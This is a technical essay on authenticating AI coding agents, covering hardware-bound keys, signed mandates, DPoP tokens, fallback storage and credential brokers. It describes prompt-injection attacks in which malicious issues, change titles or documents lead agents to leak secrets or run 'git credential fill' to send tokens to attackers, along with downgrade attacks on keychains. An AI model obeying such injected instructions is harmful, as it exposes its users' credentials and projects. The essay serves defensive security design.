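The browser takes the site's address from its own connection, not from the user. If a fake login page fools the user, the browser still finds no passkey for that site.

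An agent can't use a passkey unattended because each login requires a human gesture, and a program has no standard way to enrol by itself. A developer could write software that imitates a passkey device and sets both flags that tell a website a person was there, but those flags would be false. Ganesan replaces them with one flag indicating that the agent is acting within its permissions and another indicating that a person approved the particular action.

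The design divides the work among three programs. The agent is the program driven by the language model and everything that program starts. Ganesan treats all of it as untrusted. The runtime launches the agent and manages its network connections. The Agent Authenticator runs with separate privileges, checks each request against the agent's permissions and has the security hardware produce a signature.

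### From registration to a release

Suppose a developer wants an agent on a laptop to fix bugs in one project on a code-hosting site that supports the design. The developer first registers the agent.

1. The runtime asks the site to register the agent, and the site replies with a fresh random value.
2. The authenticator has the laptop's TPM create a key pair for this site only. It also produces an attestation that the key is in the TPM. The attestation includes the random value, so nobody can reuse an old one.
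3. The authenticator drafts a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do. It shows the developer a plain-language version on the laptop or a phone.
4. The developer signs the mandate with a passkey. The passkey signs a challenge as usual, but the challenge is a hash of the mandate, so existing passkey devices need no changes.
5. The site checks the attestation, the signature and the mandate. It adds the agent's public key to the developer's account as a separate credential, which the developer can revoke without losing any other login.

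The mandate might contain the following.

| Part of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent's credential | A hash of the agent's public key |
| Authenticator | The one on this laptop, with hardware at level AL2 or above |
| Site | The code-hosting site |
| Permitted actions | Read one project, push to its branches, propose changes, publish releases |
| Actions that need fresh approval | Publish a release |
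| Delegation to other agents | Not allowed |
| Expiry | 30 days |

Ganesan doesn't specify which website the developer's passkey belongs to. This matters because browsers and phones generally let only a site's own pages and apps use its passkeys, so the authenticator couldn't request the signature itself. The code-hosting site would probably have to display the mandate on one of its own pages. The developer should open that page on a phone, because malware on the laptop could show one mandate and request a signature for another.

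The next day, the agent has fixed a bug and wants to propose the change to the project.

1. The runtime connects to the site and receives a challenge. It passes the challenge, the site's address and the requested action to the authenticator.
2. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this site and action and hasn't expired, and that the hardware still meets the required level.
3. The TPM signs a record of the request. The record includes the address, the challenge, the action, a hash of the mandate, the hardware level and a counter that increases each time.
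4. The site checks the signature and compares the record with the mandate it stored. It then issues a short-lived access token, and the agent proposes the change without involving the developer.

Before the agent publishes version 2.1, the authenticator sends a description of that release to the developer's phone. The developer approves it with the passkey, which signs a hash of the whole record, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action. The process is the same for an agent in a data centre, where WinMagic's presence condition doesn't apply.

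However, the site issues an access token after the approval, and Ganesan doesn't require the site to limit that token to the approved release. A DPoP signature covers the address of a request but not its contents. A token meant for version 2.1 might therefore let the agent upload a different file to the same address. The site could prevent this by putting a hash of the approved file in the token and checking the uploaded file against it.

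The counter could cause false alarms. If the site receives a number no higher than the last one, it treats the key as copied and revokes it. But agents often send several requests at once, and these may arrive out of order. Report URI had to relax a similar rule because simultaneous renewals were logging out legitimate users. Keeping a list of recent numbers and rejecting only repeats would be safer.

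### Why the runtime supplies the address

A malicious document can cause a language model to mistake a lookalike address for the real site's. If the model supplied the address to be signed, it could name the real site while connected to the attacker's server, and the attacker could forward the signature to the real site. In Ganesan's design, the runtime takes the address from the live TLS connection, as a browser does for a passkey. The agent has no key for the attacker's address, so the authenticator cannot produce a signature.

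This works well for connections that the runtime makes itself. Coding agents also start other programs, such as Git, that open their own connections, and the runtime would have to route that traffic through itself to identify its destination. SSH doesn't use TLS, so the runtime would need to identify the server another way, such as by its public key.

Checking the address also doesn't protect against attacks within a site. Hidden instructions that an attacker posts on GitHub share an address with the victim's private projects, so only the mandate can keep the agent from mixing the two.

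### Four keys and four assurance levels

| Key | What it is for | Where it is kept | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | Signing mandates and approvals | The person's passkey device | Long-lived |
| Authenticator identity key | Identifying the authenticator | Secure hardware | As long as the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | Signing one agent's requests to one site | Secure hardware | On a laptop, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
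| Evidence key | Signing the log of the agent's actions | Secure hardware | Replaced regularly |

The authenticator uses the evidence key each time it allows or refuses a request. Each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry, and every signed request carries the latest hash to the site. If someone deletes an entry, the sites have evidence that it existed. An administrator can still switch the authenticator off, but this leaves a visible gap in the log. The log reliably covers only actions that use a credential. For local actions such as file edits, it depends on what the runtime reports.

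If the work moves from the laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key and a narrower mandate, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop. An agent that passes work to another agent must also narrow the mandate, so permissions can only shrink along the chain.

Ganesan sorts hardware into four assurance levels so that a site doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's attestation format.

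| Level | Where the agent's key is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In an enclave that also isolates the agent's code | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX or AWS Nitro |
| AL2 | In dedicated security hardware, with the agent running outside it | TPM 2.0 or Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL1 | In a system key store without hardware isolation, or with a cloud provider's identity service | A cloud server without an enclave |
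| AL0 | In software | A key file on disk |

A site can then apply one rule, such as Ganesan's example "publishing requires AL2 and human approval", to every kind of machine. Under that rule, an agent using a laptop's TPM could publish once its owner approved, while an agent with a software key could not, even with approval.

The levels hide some important differences. A copyable virtual TPM or a chip with the ROCA flaw could easily be counted as AL2, so whoever translates attestations into levels has to track such problems. The order of the levels is also debatable, because TEE.fail let people with physical access to a server forge the evidence for AL3. A site operator worried mainly about stolen keys might reasonably prefer a TPM in a locked office to an enclave on a stranger's server.

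### Key-bound tokens and who accepts them

The site's access token works only with the agent's key. Under DPoP, an IETF standard, the server can put a hash of the agent's public key in the access token, and the service compares that hash with the key that signed each request. The standard also covers refresh tokens.

Every request therefore needs a signature from the hardware. If each signature takes 200 milliseconds, the median Google measured for Chrome's bound sessions, an agent that makes 300 requests will spend a minute waiting for signatures. One agent could work with that delay, but several busy agents would have to queue for the chip, as they did in the Huawei experiment.

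DPoP is already used outside agent tools. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) reports that the protocol behind the social network Bluesky requires it, and that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for banking and other sensitive services, accepts it. Curity's identity server can issue DPoP tokens. Curity's *DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession)* notes that clients don't need certificates, which makes DPoP practical for mobile apps and other programs that would have difficulty managing them.

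MCP, which matters more to most agents, still relies on bearer tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July release, requires clients to send access tokens in a bearer header and doesn't include DPoP among its standards. Neither of the two official authorization extensions that the project listed in August added DPoP. Ganesan nevertheless counts MCP with DPoP among the existing mechanisms that the authenticator could use.

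Support may come in 2027. Earlier this year, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* mentioned a DPoP proposal under review but didn't make it a priority. The maintainers have since made it one. In a roadmap updated on 16 November, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project set the next release for 30 March, with changes due about two and a half months earlier. The working group responsible for finishing DPoP was still forming, so DPoP could easily miss that release.

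Most MCP servers would also need to adopt OAuth before they could use DPoP. Ganesan cites a 2025 Astrix Security study of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

Companies may be able to start sooner through an identity provider, the system that manages their employees' logins. With a draft OAuth extension called ID-JAG, the identity provider controls which applications an agent may use on an employee's behalf. MCP's version of this arrangement is now stable, according to the project's August announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Ganesan would have the agent also present its signed statement, to show who is acting for the employee. But the identity provider would need to be updated to check that statement, and the application might still receive a bearer token.

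### Services that accept only bearer tokens

For a service that accepts only an API key or plain token, the authenticator can act as a broker. It obtains the token, keeps it from the model and records the action no higher than AL1, even if the laptop has a TPM. This cap makes sense because the TPM can't stop a thief from using a copied token elsewhere. The service has no information about the mandate's limits, so they apply only to requests that go through the authenticator.

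Git would make it hard to keep the token from the agent. Ganesan proposes to give Git its tokens through a helper program, so that none remain on disk. But Git needs the actual token, and `git credential fill` prints it. Since the agent usually starts Git, the token would reach the agent, which Ganesan defines as untrusted. A malicious document could then contain instructions for the agent to run that command and send the token to an attacker.

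The broker could avoid this by adding the token outside the agent's sandbox, as NVIDIA's gateway does. SSH is another option because the hardware only has to return a signature. However, Ganesan wants SSH signatures to carry a hash of the mandate, which existing servers couldn't check.

### Deciding which program is asking

The weakest step in the design is identifying which program is requesting a signature. Ganesan's authenticator signs only for processes it launched, which it identifies by lineage (the chain of programs that started one another) and, where the operating system allows, by code signature. This rule is meant to stop malware running as the same user, such as the install script of a compromised package, from getting signatures.

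Coding agents install packages themselves, so Ganesan's own example of malware can pass the lineage check meant to stop it. Suppose the agent runs an install command, and the installer starts a malicious script that requests a signature. The authenticator traces the script back through the installer and the agent to a process that the authenticator launched, so the check passes.

The authenticator could instead accept requests only from the runtime and not from anything the runtime starts. That would be better, but a script running under the same account might send its request to the runtime or tamper with it. A code signature identifies who made a program but doesn't show who is controlling it. Claude Code's Keychain item had the same weakness.

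Malware that arrives in another way could start a new agent session and give it instructions, as the s1ngularity script did, and the lineage would be legitimate.

The mandate would still limit the damage. In the example, a malicious script could push code to the project's branches but couldn't publish a release without the developer's passkey. A push alone can do serious harm if the project automatically runs new code on a server that holds other secrets.

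Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature, and that an administrator could defeat the lineage check. Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines for agents. These would separate the agent from malware elsewhere on the laptop, but not from an install script that the agent runs inside its own virtual machine. The developer should have packages installed and their code run in another virtual machine with no access to the authenticator.

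Ganesan also plans to verify the protocol with a tool such as Tamarin, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The analysis could confirm that an approval can't be reused or that delegation never adds permissions. It probably wouldn't reveal the install-script problem, because the model would normally be built on the assumption that the authenticator answers only the right program.

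### Ganesan's verdict on five incidents

Ganesan estimates how the design would have affected five real incidents. The estimates are the author's judgments, based on published accounts, and not measurements.

In the GitHub MCP injection of 2025, an attacker posted a malicious issue, a kind of bug report, in a public project. An agent read the issue and copied material from private projects into a public proposal for a code change. It could do this because a single token gave it access to every project its user could reach.

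In the 2026 attack "Comment and Control", malicious instructions in the title of a proposed change hijacked several coding agents. The agents were running in automated build systems, where they had access to the projects' secrets, and they leaked those secrets through the code-hosting site itself.

Ganesan also considers a group of attacks that used a project's branch names and settings files to bypass coding agents' built-in protections. The other two cases are s1ngularity and the Shai-Hulud worm.

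| Incident | Ganesan's judgment | Ganesan's reason | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP injection | Contained | The mandate covers only named projects | The mandate doesn't combine private and public projects |
| Comment and Control | Blocked | The agent's environment contains no secrets | The owner has moved all secrets out of it |
| Attacks on built-in protections | Contained | The authenticator applies its limits from outside the agent | The attacker doesn't gain administrator rights |
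| s1ngularity | Blocked | There are no credentials on disk to copy | The developer has removed every old key and token |
| Shai-Hulud | Blocked | Publishing needs a person's approval | The package registry enforces this, and the person refuses |

The GitHub judgment depends heavily on how people write their mandates. A developer whose agent works on a private program and its public website would probably put both projects in one mandate, and the agent could then copy from one to the other. A separate mandate for each task would prevent this but require more approvals.

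"Blocked" is too strong for s1ngularity and Comment and Control, since one forgotten token would be enough for an attacker. Forgotten tokens are common. Ganesan cites a survey by the security company GitGuardian that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid. "Blocked" is more convincing for Shai-Hulud, though someone used to approving releases might still have approved some infected ones.

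### AAuth, PTV and the FIDO Alliance

Other proposals cover parts of the same problem. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an individual draft like WinMagic's, gives every running agent its own identifier and signing key. The agent signs every request, so no token works without a signature. The agent doesn't have to register with a service in advance, because its first signed request can serve as the registration.

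AAuth's closest equivalent to a mandate is a mission, which the agent proposes and its user approves. A mission describes the task in ordinary prose and can also list approved tools. A "person server" chosen by the user keeps a log and checks whether each new request it receives fits the mission's intent. This suits open-ended work better than Ganesan's fixed list of actions, but it may also make it easier for an attacker to disguise a request, as happened with the file name in the Huawei experiment. Hardt lets each platform decide how an agent proves its identity when it first gets its credentials, so AAuth alone doesn't guarantee that the signing key is in hardware.

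*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to prove that it is running an approved model and policy. The protocol ties the agent's identity to a TPM or a secure enclave. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a hospital could check that a diagnosis came from an approved model without exposing patient records. Generating a proof took about 187 milliseconds in an early prototype.

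Damodaran acknowledges that PTV doesn't detect prompt injection, so a hijacked agent could still present a valid proof. PTV also doesn't detect whether someone has replaced or retrained the model since enrolment, which is a serious gap in a protocol meant mainly to establish which model is running.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has a better chance of getting a standard widely adopted. In April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication and work on agent payments that draws on contributions from Google and Mastercard. The authentication group is developing ways for people to delegate tasks without giving agents their raw credentials, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. It also wants services to be able to tell a person's actions from an agent's, which is also the purpose of Ganesan's separate credentials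 and approval flag. The work was still at an early stage in September, when the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, called in World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) for the industry to establish open standards.

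## When no suitable hardware is available

Many agents run on machines with no security chip they can use, so they would start at the bottom of Ganesan's scale of assurance levels. Their software has to either refuse to run, store the credential with less protection, or get help from another machine.

### Why a chip or keychain may be out of reach

Agents often run in containers, isolated environments that share one computer's operating system kernel. The computer may have a TPM, but programs in a container usually can't access it. Even outside containers, many Linux systems let only the administrator or a privileged group use the TPM, according to a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference. According to the same talk, TPM use is low because of competing software libraries and the lack of a standard key format.

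Continuous integration (CI) runners, the temporary machines that build and test code automatically, often can't use a keychain either, because nobody logs in to unlock it.

Remote logins can cause problems even on machines that have a keychain. The blogger oldeucryptoboi describes how Claude Code on a Mac reported "Not logged in" over SSH, even after a successful login. The blogger's fix is to copy the login from the Keychain to the plaintext file that Claude Code also reads, and to repeat this after every new login. Because unlocking the Keychain made no difference, the blogger attributes the problem to the Keychain item's access list. That explanation fits poorly with Silverfort's finding that the same Apple tool could read the item without a prompt. Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage*, the documentation for a monitoring tool, suggests instead that unlocking the Keychain in one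 terminal may not unlock it in another. If so, the blogger could have avoided the plaintext copy by unlocking the Keychain in the right session.

An ordinary upgrade can also break a program's access to its stored credentials. GitGuardian's ggshield, which searches code for exposed secrets, keeps its own token in the Mac's Keychain. *feat(auth): surface credential-store failures and add ggshield auth status*, a code change AGallouin proposed in June 2026, explains that macOS ties the Keychain item to the program's location on disk. After an upgrade moved the program, ggshield could no longer update the item, so it silently saved the token in plaintext.

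Some chips work but can't produce the right kind of signature. vex-hardware, a library that gives AI agents an identity, uses Ed25519 keys, which TPMs generally can't sign with. On Windows, the code in *vex-hardware 1.1.3* on docs.rs instead has the TPM encrypt the agent's key with an RSA key that stays in the chip. To sign, the library has the TPM decrypt the agent's key, signs in ordinary memory and then erases the copy, so the TPM protects the key only while it is stored.

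One chip may also have to serve too many agents. In the Huawei experiment, two thirds of signing calls failed when 20 agents shared one TPM. *TPM Email Attestation* (2026), an individual IETF draft meant to discourage spam, would require a separate physical TPM for each sender identity. A spammer would then need 1,000 machines for 1,000 identities, but a company also couldn't give several agents on one server their own identities.

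If a service accepts only an API key, a security chip can only encrypt that key on disk, even if the chip is fast and supports every signature type.

### gcx: from a warning to an explicit choice

gcx is a monitoring tool that gives people and agents command-line access to Grafana's dashboards, alerts and data. Grafana Labs' *gcx* (2026) announced its general release on 28 July. The tool normally keeps tokens in the operating system's credential store and puts only a reference in its configuration file.

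Grafana Labs has documented two rules for gcx on computers without such a store. The more permissive rule came first, judging by dated versions of the documentation. In August 2026, gcx could save a new credential in a plaintext file and print a warning. Later versions allow plaintext only if the user has turned the keychain off.

Even the August rule was fairly strict. It did not let gcx write a plaintext copy just because the store was locked, or to replace a credential already in the store. Claude Code, by contrast, falls back to a file when the Keychain is locked.

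The newer rule also limits who can turn the keychain off. gcx ignores a "keychain off" setting in a configuration file it finds in a project folder unless the user deliberately selects that file, since a stranger may have contributed it. If someone mistypes the value of the environment variable that controls the keychain, gcx leaves the keychain on.

If a user turns the keychain off and then logs in again, gcx writes the new credential to the file but can't delete the old one from the keychain. Grafana Labs tells users to delete the old credential themselves, and says this is required when replacing a leaked one.

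gcx also checks for sandboxes that let an agent read the credential store but not write to it. Before an OAuth login or refresh, it writes, reads and deletes a random test value. If the test fails, gcx stops and leaves the existing login unchanged. Without this check, it might get a new refresh token, fail to save it and find that the old one no longer worked.

For CI systems and agents, the gcx instructions on pkg.go.dev suggest supplying tokens in environment variables. This avoids storing them in a plaintext file, but an agent with a command line can print its environment variables as easily as it can read a file.

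### openclaw-crypto: from the Keychain to memory

openclaw-crypto gives an agent a private key with which it can act on a user's cryptocurrency account. Its storage module, *Agent Keystore*, tries the Mac's Keychain first. If that fails, it encrypts the key with a passphrase and saves it in a file. As a last resort, it keeps the key only in memory.

Keeping the key only in memory protects it from someone who copies the disk, but the agent loses the key when it restarts. The user can still reach the money with a separate owner key. The encrypted file is only as safe as its passphrase. The module can read the passphrase from an environment variable, and an unattended agent would probably have to supply it that way. Malware running as the same user could then read both the file and the passphrase.

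When the module stores a key, it returns the method it used, and its account records have a field for that method. The calling program can then warn the user or refuse to continue, although it doesn't have to do either. Similarly, the code for Stripe's command-line tool on pkg.go.dev includes a function that reports whether the tool has saved credentials in a plaintext file because the keychain was unavailable.

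### vex-hardware: a TPM that may not be there

ProvnAI advertises *vex-hardware 1.7.0* as a "silicon-rooted trust anchor for AI agents", but the library allows a software substitute by default. Its behaviour has varied considerably between versions.

In *vex-hardware 1.0.0* on docs.rs, the library used a TPM on Linux if the computer had one. On Windows, it used a substitute whenever the caller allowed a fallback, even if the computer had a working TPM. When called to seal a key, the substitute returned it unchanged.

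Version 1.1.3 used the TPM on Windows but not on Linux. On Linux, the sealing function returned the key unencrypted so that tests would pass until real TPM support was ready, according to a comment in the code. An owner who required hardware would not have found out, because the library's check for a Linux TPM always succeeded.

*vex-hardware 1.7.0* on docs.rs describes two ways to save an agent's key. The first encrypts the key with a password. The second uses the TPM to seal the key and uses the password only to encrypt a short fixed text, so that the password can be checked later. The second method also permits the substitute for a missing TPM. If that substitute still returns the key unchanged, choosing TPM protection on a computer without a TPM writes the key to disk in readable form, which is less safe than encrypting it with a password.

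An owner can try to prevent this by setting an environment variable that requires hardware. The main keystore object enforces this setting, as *vex_hardware/api.rs* on docs.rs shows, but the functions that save and load keys still allow the fallback. For cloud services where the agent has no TPM, ProvnAI also supports an identity based on a seed in an environment variable. Anyone who copied the seed could presumably recreate the identity elsewhere.

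ProvnAI lists logging of the hardware search as a feature, so a user may discover the downgrade by reading the log. The keystore object does not report the downgrade to the calling program, and a service that checks only the agent's signature cannot detect it.

### systemd-creds: a TPM, a key on disk or both

systemd starts and manages services on most Linux computers. Its manual, *systemd-creds(1)*, describes a tool that encrypts a service's passwords and keys. By default, the tool chooses the encryption key as follows.

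| Computer | What the tool uses |
|---|---|
| TPM and persistent disk | A key from the TPM combined with a key on disk |
| Persistent disk but no usable TPM | The key on disk |
| TPM but no persistent disk | The key from the TPM |
| Neither | Nothing, and encryption fails |

Only the administrator can read the key on disk, so encrypting with it protects the credential from the computer's other users, but not from someone who copies the whole disk, because the copy contains both the key and the encrypted credential. The encrypted file records which keys it needs, but the manual mentions no warning when the tool encrypts without the TPM. An owner who wants the TPM can require it, and the tool will then fail on a computer without one.

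The sandbox software described in terok-ai's *systemd_creds* uses systemd-creds to protect the passphrase for its vault of secrets. It lets systemd choose between the TPM and the disk. It doesn't tie the passphrase to startup measurements, because the user would then have to reseal it after every kernel update. Leaving out startup measurements is reasonable for an agent's credentials.

Since systemd 257, programs without administrator rights can ask systemd to decrypt their user's credentials. This suits an agent, but other code running as the same user can make the same request. Systemd checks the credential's name, but this doesn't stop such code because terok-ai publishes the name in its code.

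### Who learns of the downgrade

| Tool | Without its preferred protection | Does the user learn? | Does the relying party learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gcx, August 2026 | Saves new credentials in plaintext if there is no store | Yes, from a warning | No |
| gcx, later versions | Refuses, unless the user has turned the keychain off | Yes | No |
| openclaw-crypto | Uses an encrypted file, then memory | If the calling program passes it on | No |
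| vex-hardware | Uses a software substitute | If they read the log | Only if it requires attestation |
| systemd-creds | Uses the key on disk | If they check | No |

gcx could not easily inform the relying party, because a bearer token is the same string wherever the user keeps it. With a non-exportable key, the relying party has a better chance. If the chip becomes unavailable, the software has to create and register a new key, and the relying party can ask for evidence about it at that point.

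EVE-OS is an operating system for computers outside data centres. According to its *TPM Manager*, a device without a usable TPM creates its keys in software, and the system marks each certificate as TPM-backed or not. A server can then give a device with software keys fewer permissions. However, the device's own software makes the mark, so a server that doesn't trust that software also needs the TPM's attestation.

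### One job in a fresh container

Suppose a company starts a fresh cloud container in which a coding agent has 20 minutes to fix a bug. The agent needs an API token to read error logs from a monitoring service and an SSH key to push the fix. The container has no TPM, keychain or persistent disk, and nobody is there to type a password.

The agent's software could refuse to run. Grida's *credential custody* describes a command-line tool that reports an error if the credential store is missing or locked, and never silently writes a plaintext copy. Refusing is right for a key that signs software releases, because the agent can prepare the release and leave the signing to another machine. Refusing may achieve little for the monitoring token, because a developer with a deadline will probably put the token in an environment variable, where the agent can read it.

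Weak storage with a warning is easier to justify here than on a laptop. The container's disk disappears after 20 minutes, so nobody will find the token in an old backup or on a stolen computer. The main dangers are a malicious document and a malicious package, and a keychain that returns the token to the agent would not stop either one. The company should limit the token to reading logs and have it expire soon after the job ends.

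The warning is less useful, because gcx would print it to a terminal that only the agent reads. The company's deployment system should instead record that the token is weakly protected, so that whoever issues it can restrict it. Software should also refuse to store a credential if its weaker method would give no protection. When there is no keychain, audex, whose code is on docs.rs, derives an encryption key from a secret random value and prints a warning. If it can't load or create that value, it stops, because other users of the computer could work out the key from the other inputs.

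### A remote key service and its first credential

The company could keep the SSH key in a remote HSM, where neither the agent nor a malicious package could copy it. The monitoring service still needs the token itself, which a remote vault could supply for the length of the job.

But the HSM and the vault have to authenticate each caller. If the company gives the container a password for the vault, that password needs protection just as the original token did, and it may give access to more secrets.

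Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, describe a design for agents that query databases.

1. A user logs in through Microsoft Entra ID, a company login service, and gets a token that names the user and their groups.
2. The agent's program sends Entra this token along with its own client secret. Entra returns a new token that identifies both the user and the agent.
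3. The agent passes the new token to an MCP server, which uses it to log in to the vault.
4. The vault checks that the token names the expected agent and tool, and uses the person's groups to decide which permissions to grant.
5. The vault creates a temporary database password. The MCP server uses it and returns only the results to the agent.

This design keeps the database password away from the agent and lets the company trace each query to a person. It also makes the agent depend on the vault being available, as Lynch and Panchal note. The company still has to store the first credential, the client secret in step 2, somewhere. A thief who stole only that secret couldn't complete the exchange, because it also requires a current user's token. But the coding agent in the container may be working at night, when no user is there to log in and provide that token.

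The cloud platform can confirm the container's identity, so the company doesn't have to put a secret in the container's image, where it might remain for years. Because the platform started the container, it can identify the job running there. It gives the container a short-lived signed token that names the job. The vault or HSM service checks the platform's signature and the job's name, then supplies the monitoring token or signs the login.

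The platform's token is usually a bearer secret that any program in the container can request. A malicious package could send it to an attacker, who could log in to the vault from elsewhere until the token expired, unless the vault also checked where the request came from. Any secrets the attacker obtained from the vault might remain valid after that. Platform identity removes the need to store a first credential, but it doesn't separate the agent from malicious code it runs.

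### CapSeal: letting a broker make the request

A broker provides that separation. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) describes one that controls what the agent can do with each credential. To read the error logs, the agent would follow these steps.

1. It opens a session with the broker. The broker asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the connection, so the agent can't simply claim an identity.
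2. It asks for permission to use the monitoring token for a particular kind of request, such as reading logs from one address.
3. The broker applies its policy. It can approve the permission, refuse it or require further approval.
4. If the broker approves, it gives the agent a handle that works only in this session. The handle has an expiry time and a limit on the number of uses.
5. The agent sends the handle with its request. The broker checks the destination, the size and the format, and rejects any login header that the agent has added.
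6. The broker adds the real token, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply. It also records the action in a log that reveals later changes.

Each request also carries a sequence number, a random value and the time, so that nobody can replay it. As with NVIDIA's gateway, a malicious document could still lead the agent to make harmful requests within the permitted limits.

For SSH, CapSeal's broker runs an approved command on the remote server. Jin and colleagues chose this over giving the agent signatures, because an agent with a signature could open a connection and do anything the server allowed. Their sample permission specifies one server, one user and a command with at most three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. An ordinary Git push doesn't work this way, since Git needs to control the connection. The company would have to add a special action that takes the finished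 fix and pushes it to one branch.

Jin and colleagues evaluated CapSeal by comparing it with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. They report the results, although they mention only "an evaluation plan" in the abstract.

| Test | Two systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for an API key | Revealed in every trial | Never revealed |
| Prompt asks for an SSH key | Never revealed | Never revealed |
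| Prompt asks for a forbidden web request or SSH command | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Legitimate request | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |

Only the API-key test shows an advantage for CapSeal. The agent never had the key, so the result is convincing but was almost certain in advance. The forbidden-request test provides no evidence that CapSeal's limits work, since those requests also failed without them. The published confidence interval implies about 100 trials of each kind, all with fixed prompts and scripted programs. A better test would use attacks that succeed against an ordinary agent, as the Huawei experiment did.

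CapSeal added a negligible delay of 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a local SSH command. The SSH figure excludes the login because the connection was already open when timing began.

CapSeal's protection assumes the attacker doesn't have administrator rights on the machine. Agents in containers often run as the administrator of their own container, so a broker in the same container might not be able to keep its secrets from them. The company should run the broker in a separate container or on the host. Jin and colleagues also discuss moving the broker into an enclave, but the tested prototype has no hardware protection.

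The broker needs a first credential too. In this example, the platform can give its identity token to the broker's container, and the broker can use it to fetch the monitoring token from the vault. The company must also prevent the agent's container from obtaining an identity with access to the same vault. This combination is the best choice for the monitoring token because a malicious package in the agent's container would find no useful credential to copy. It takes more work to set up than an environment variable, so a small team might reasonably settle for a read-only token that expires within an hour.

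### Forcing a downgrade

Fallback rules are usually designed for hardware that is missing by accident. But an attacker who can't extract a key from a chip may try to make the chip or keychain unavailable, so that the software stores the next credential somewhere easier to reach.

Malware running under the user's account could, for instance, stop the keychain service on a Linux computer and wait for a new login. Under its August rule, gcx would have saved that login in a plaintext file and shown a warning that the user might take for a harmless glitch. Under the later rule, gcx produces an error instead. ggshield's failed Keychain update would have been even more useful to an attacker, because the user got no warning.

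A keychain failure is more dangerous when a program is saving a credential than when it is reading one, because a failed save can result in a weaker copy. A failed read helps an attacker only if a weaker copy already exists. For example, terok-ai's software moves on to its next source for the passphrase whenever systemd can't decrypt it, for any reason. This is safe if the next source is a person typing the passphrase, but not if it is a forgotten plaintext copy.

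Attackers can also change the settings that permit a fallback. A malicious project could include a gcx configuration file that turns the keychain off, so gcx ignores that setting. gcx also ties each stored credential to its server, so a project file can't redirect the credential to an attacker's server. It applies a similar check to tokens in environment variables.

These checks don't constrain an agent that follows malicious instructions and has command-line access, because it can set the environment variable itself. Even then, gcx doesn't move stored credentials into the file, so the attacker would have to get the user to log in again with the keychain off. vex-hardware is easier to downgrade because, by default, one environment variable makes its keystore object use the substitute even on a computer with a working TPM.

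systemd-creds has to prevent a different attack, in which someone plants a false credential. For computers with no TPM, the tool can "encrypt" with an empty key, which gives no protection. Anyone can create such a file, so an attacker who could write to the disk might replace an agent's token with one for the attacker's account, and the agent would then upload its work there. By default, systemd refuses these files if the computer has a TPM and Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. An owner can override the refusal, and should have a good reason to do so.

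Malware on the agent's machine can change local settings but not the relying party's records. If the relying party has registered an agent's key as TPM-backed, it should reject a software replacement until a person approves the change from another device. Without this rule, an attacker could claim that the TPM had broken and register their own key, much as malware can during a new Chrome login.

If an agent refuses to fall back to weaker storage, an attacker can stop it by breaking its keychain or overloading its TPM. For a coding agent, stopping is usually better than falling back, because the owner will notice a stopped job sooner than a copied token. An agent that keeps a factory or hospital running may need a fallback, preferably a separate credential that the owner registers in advance and that permits only essential work.
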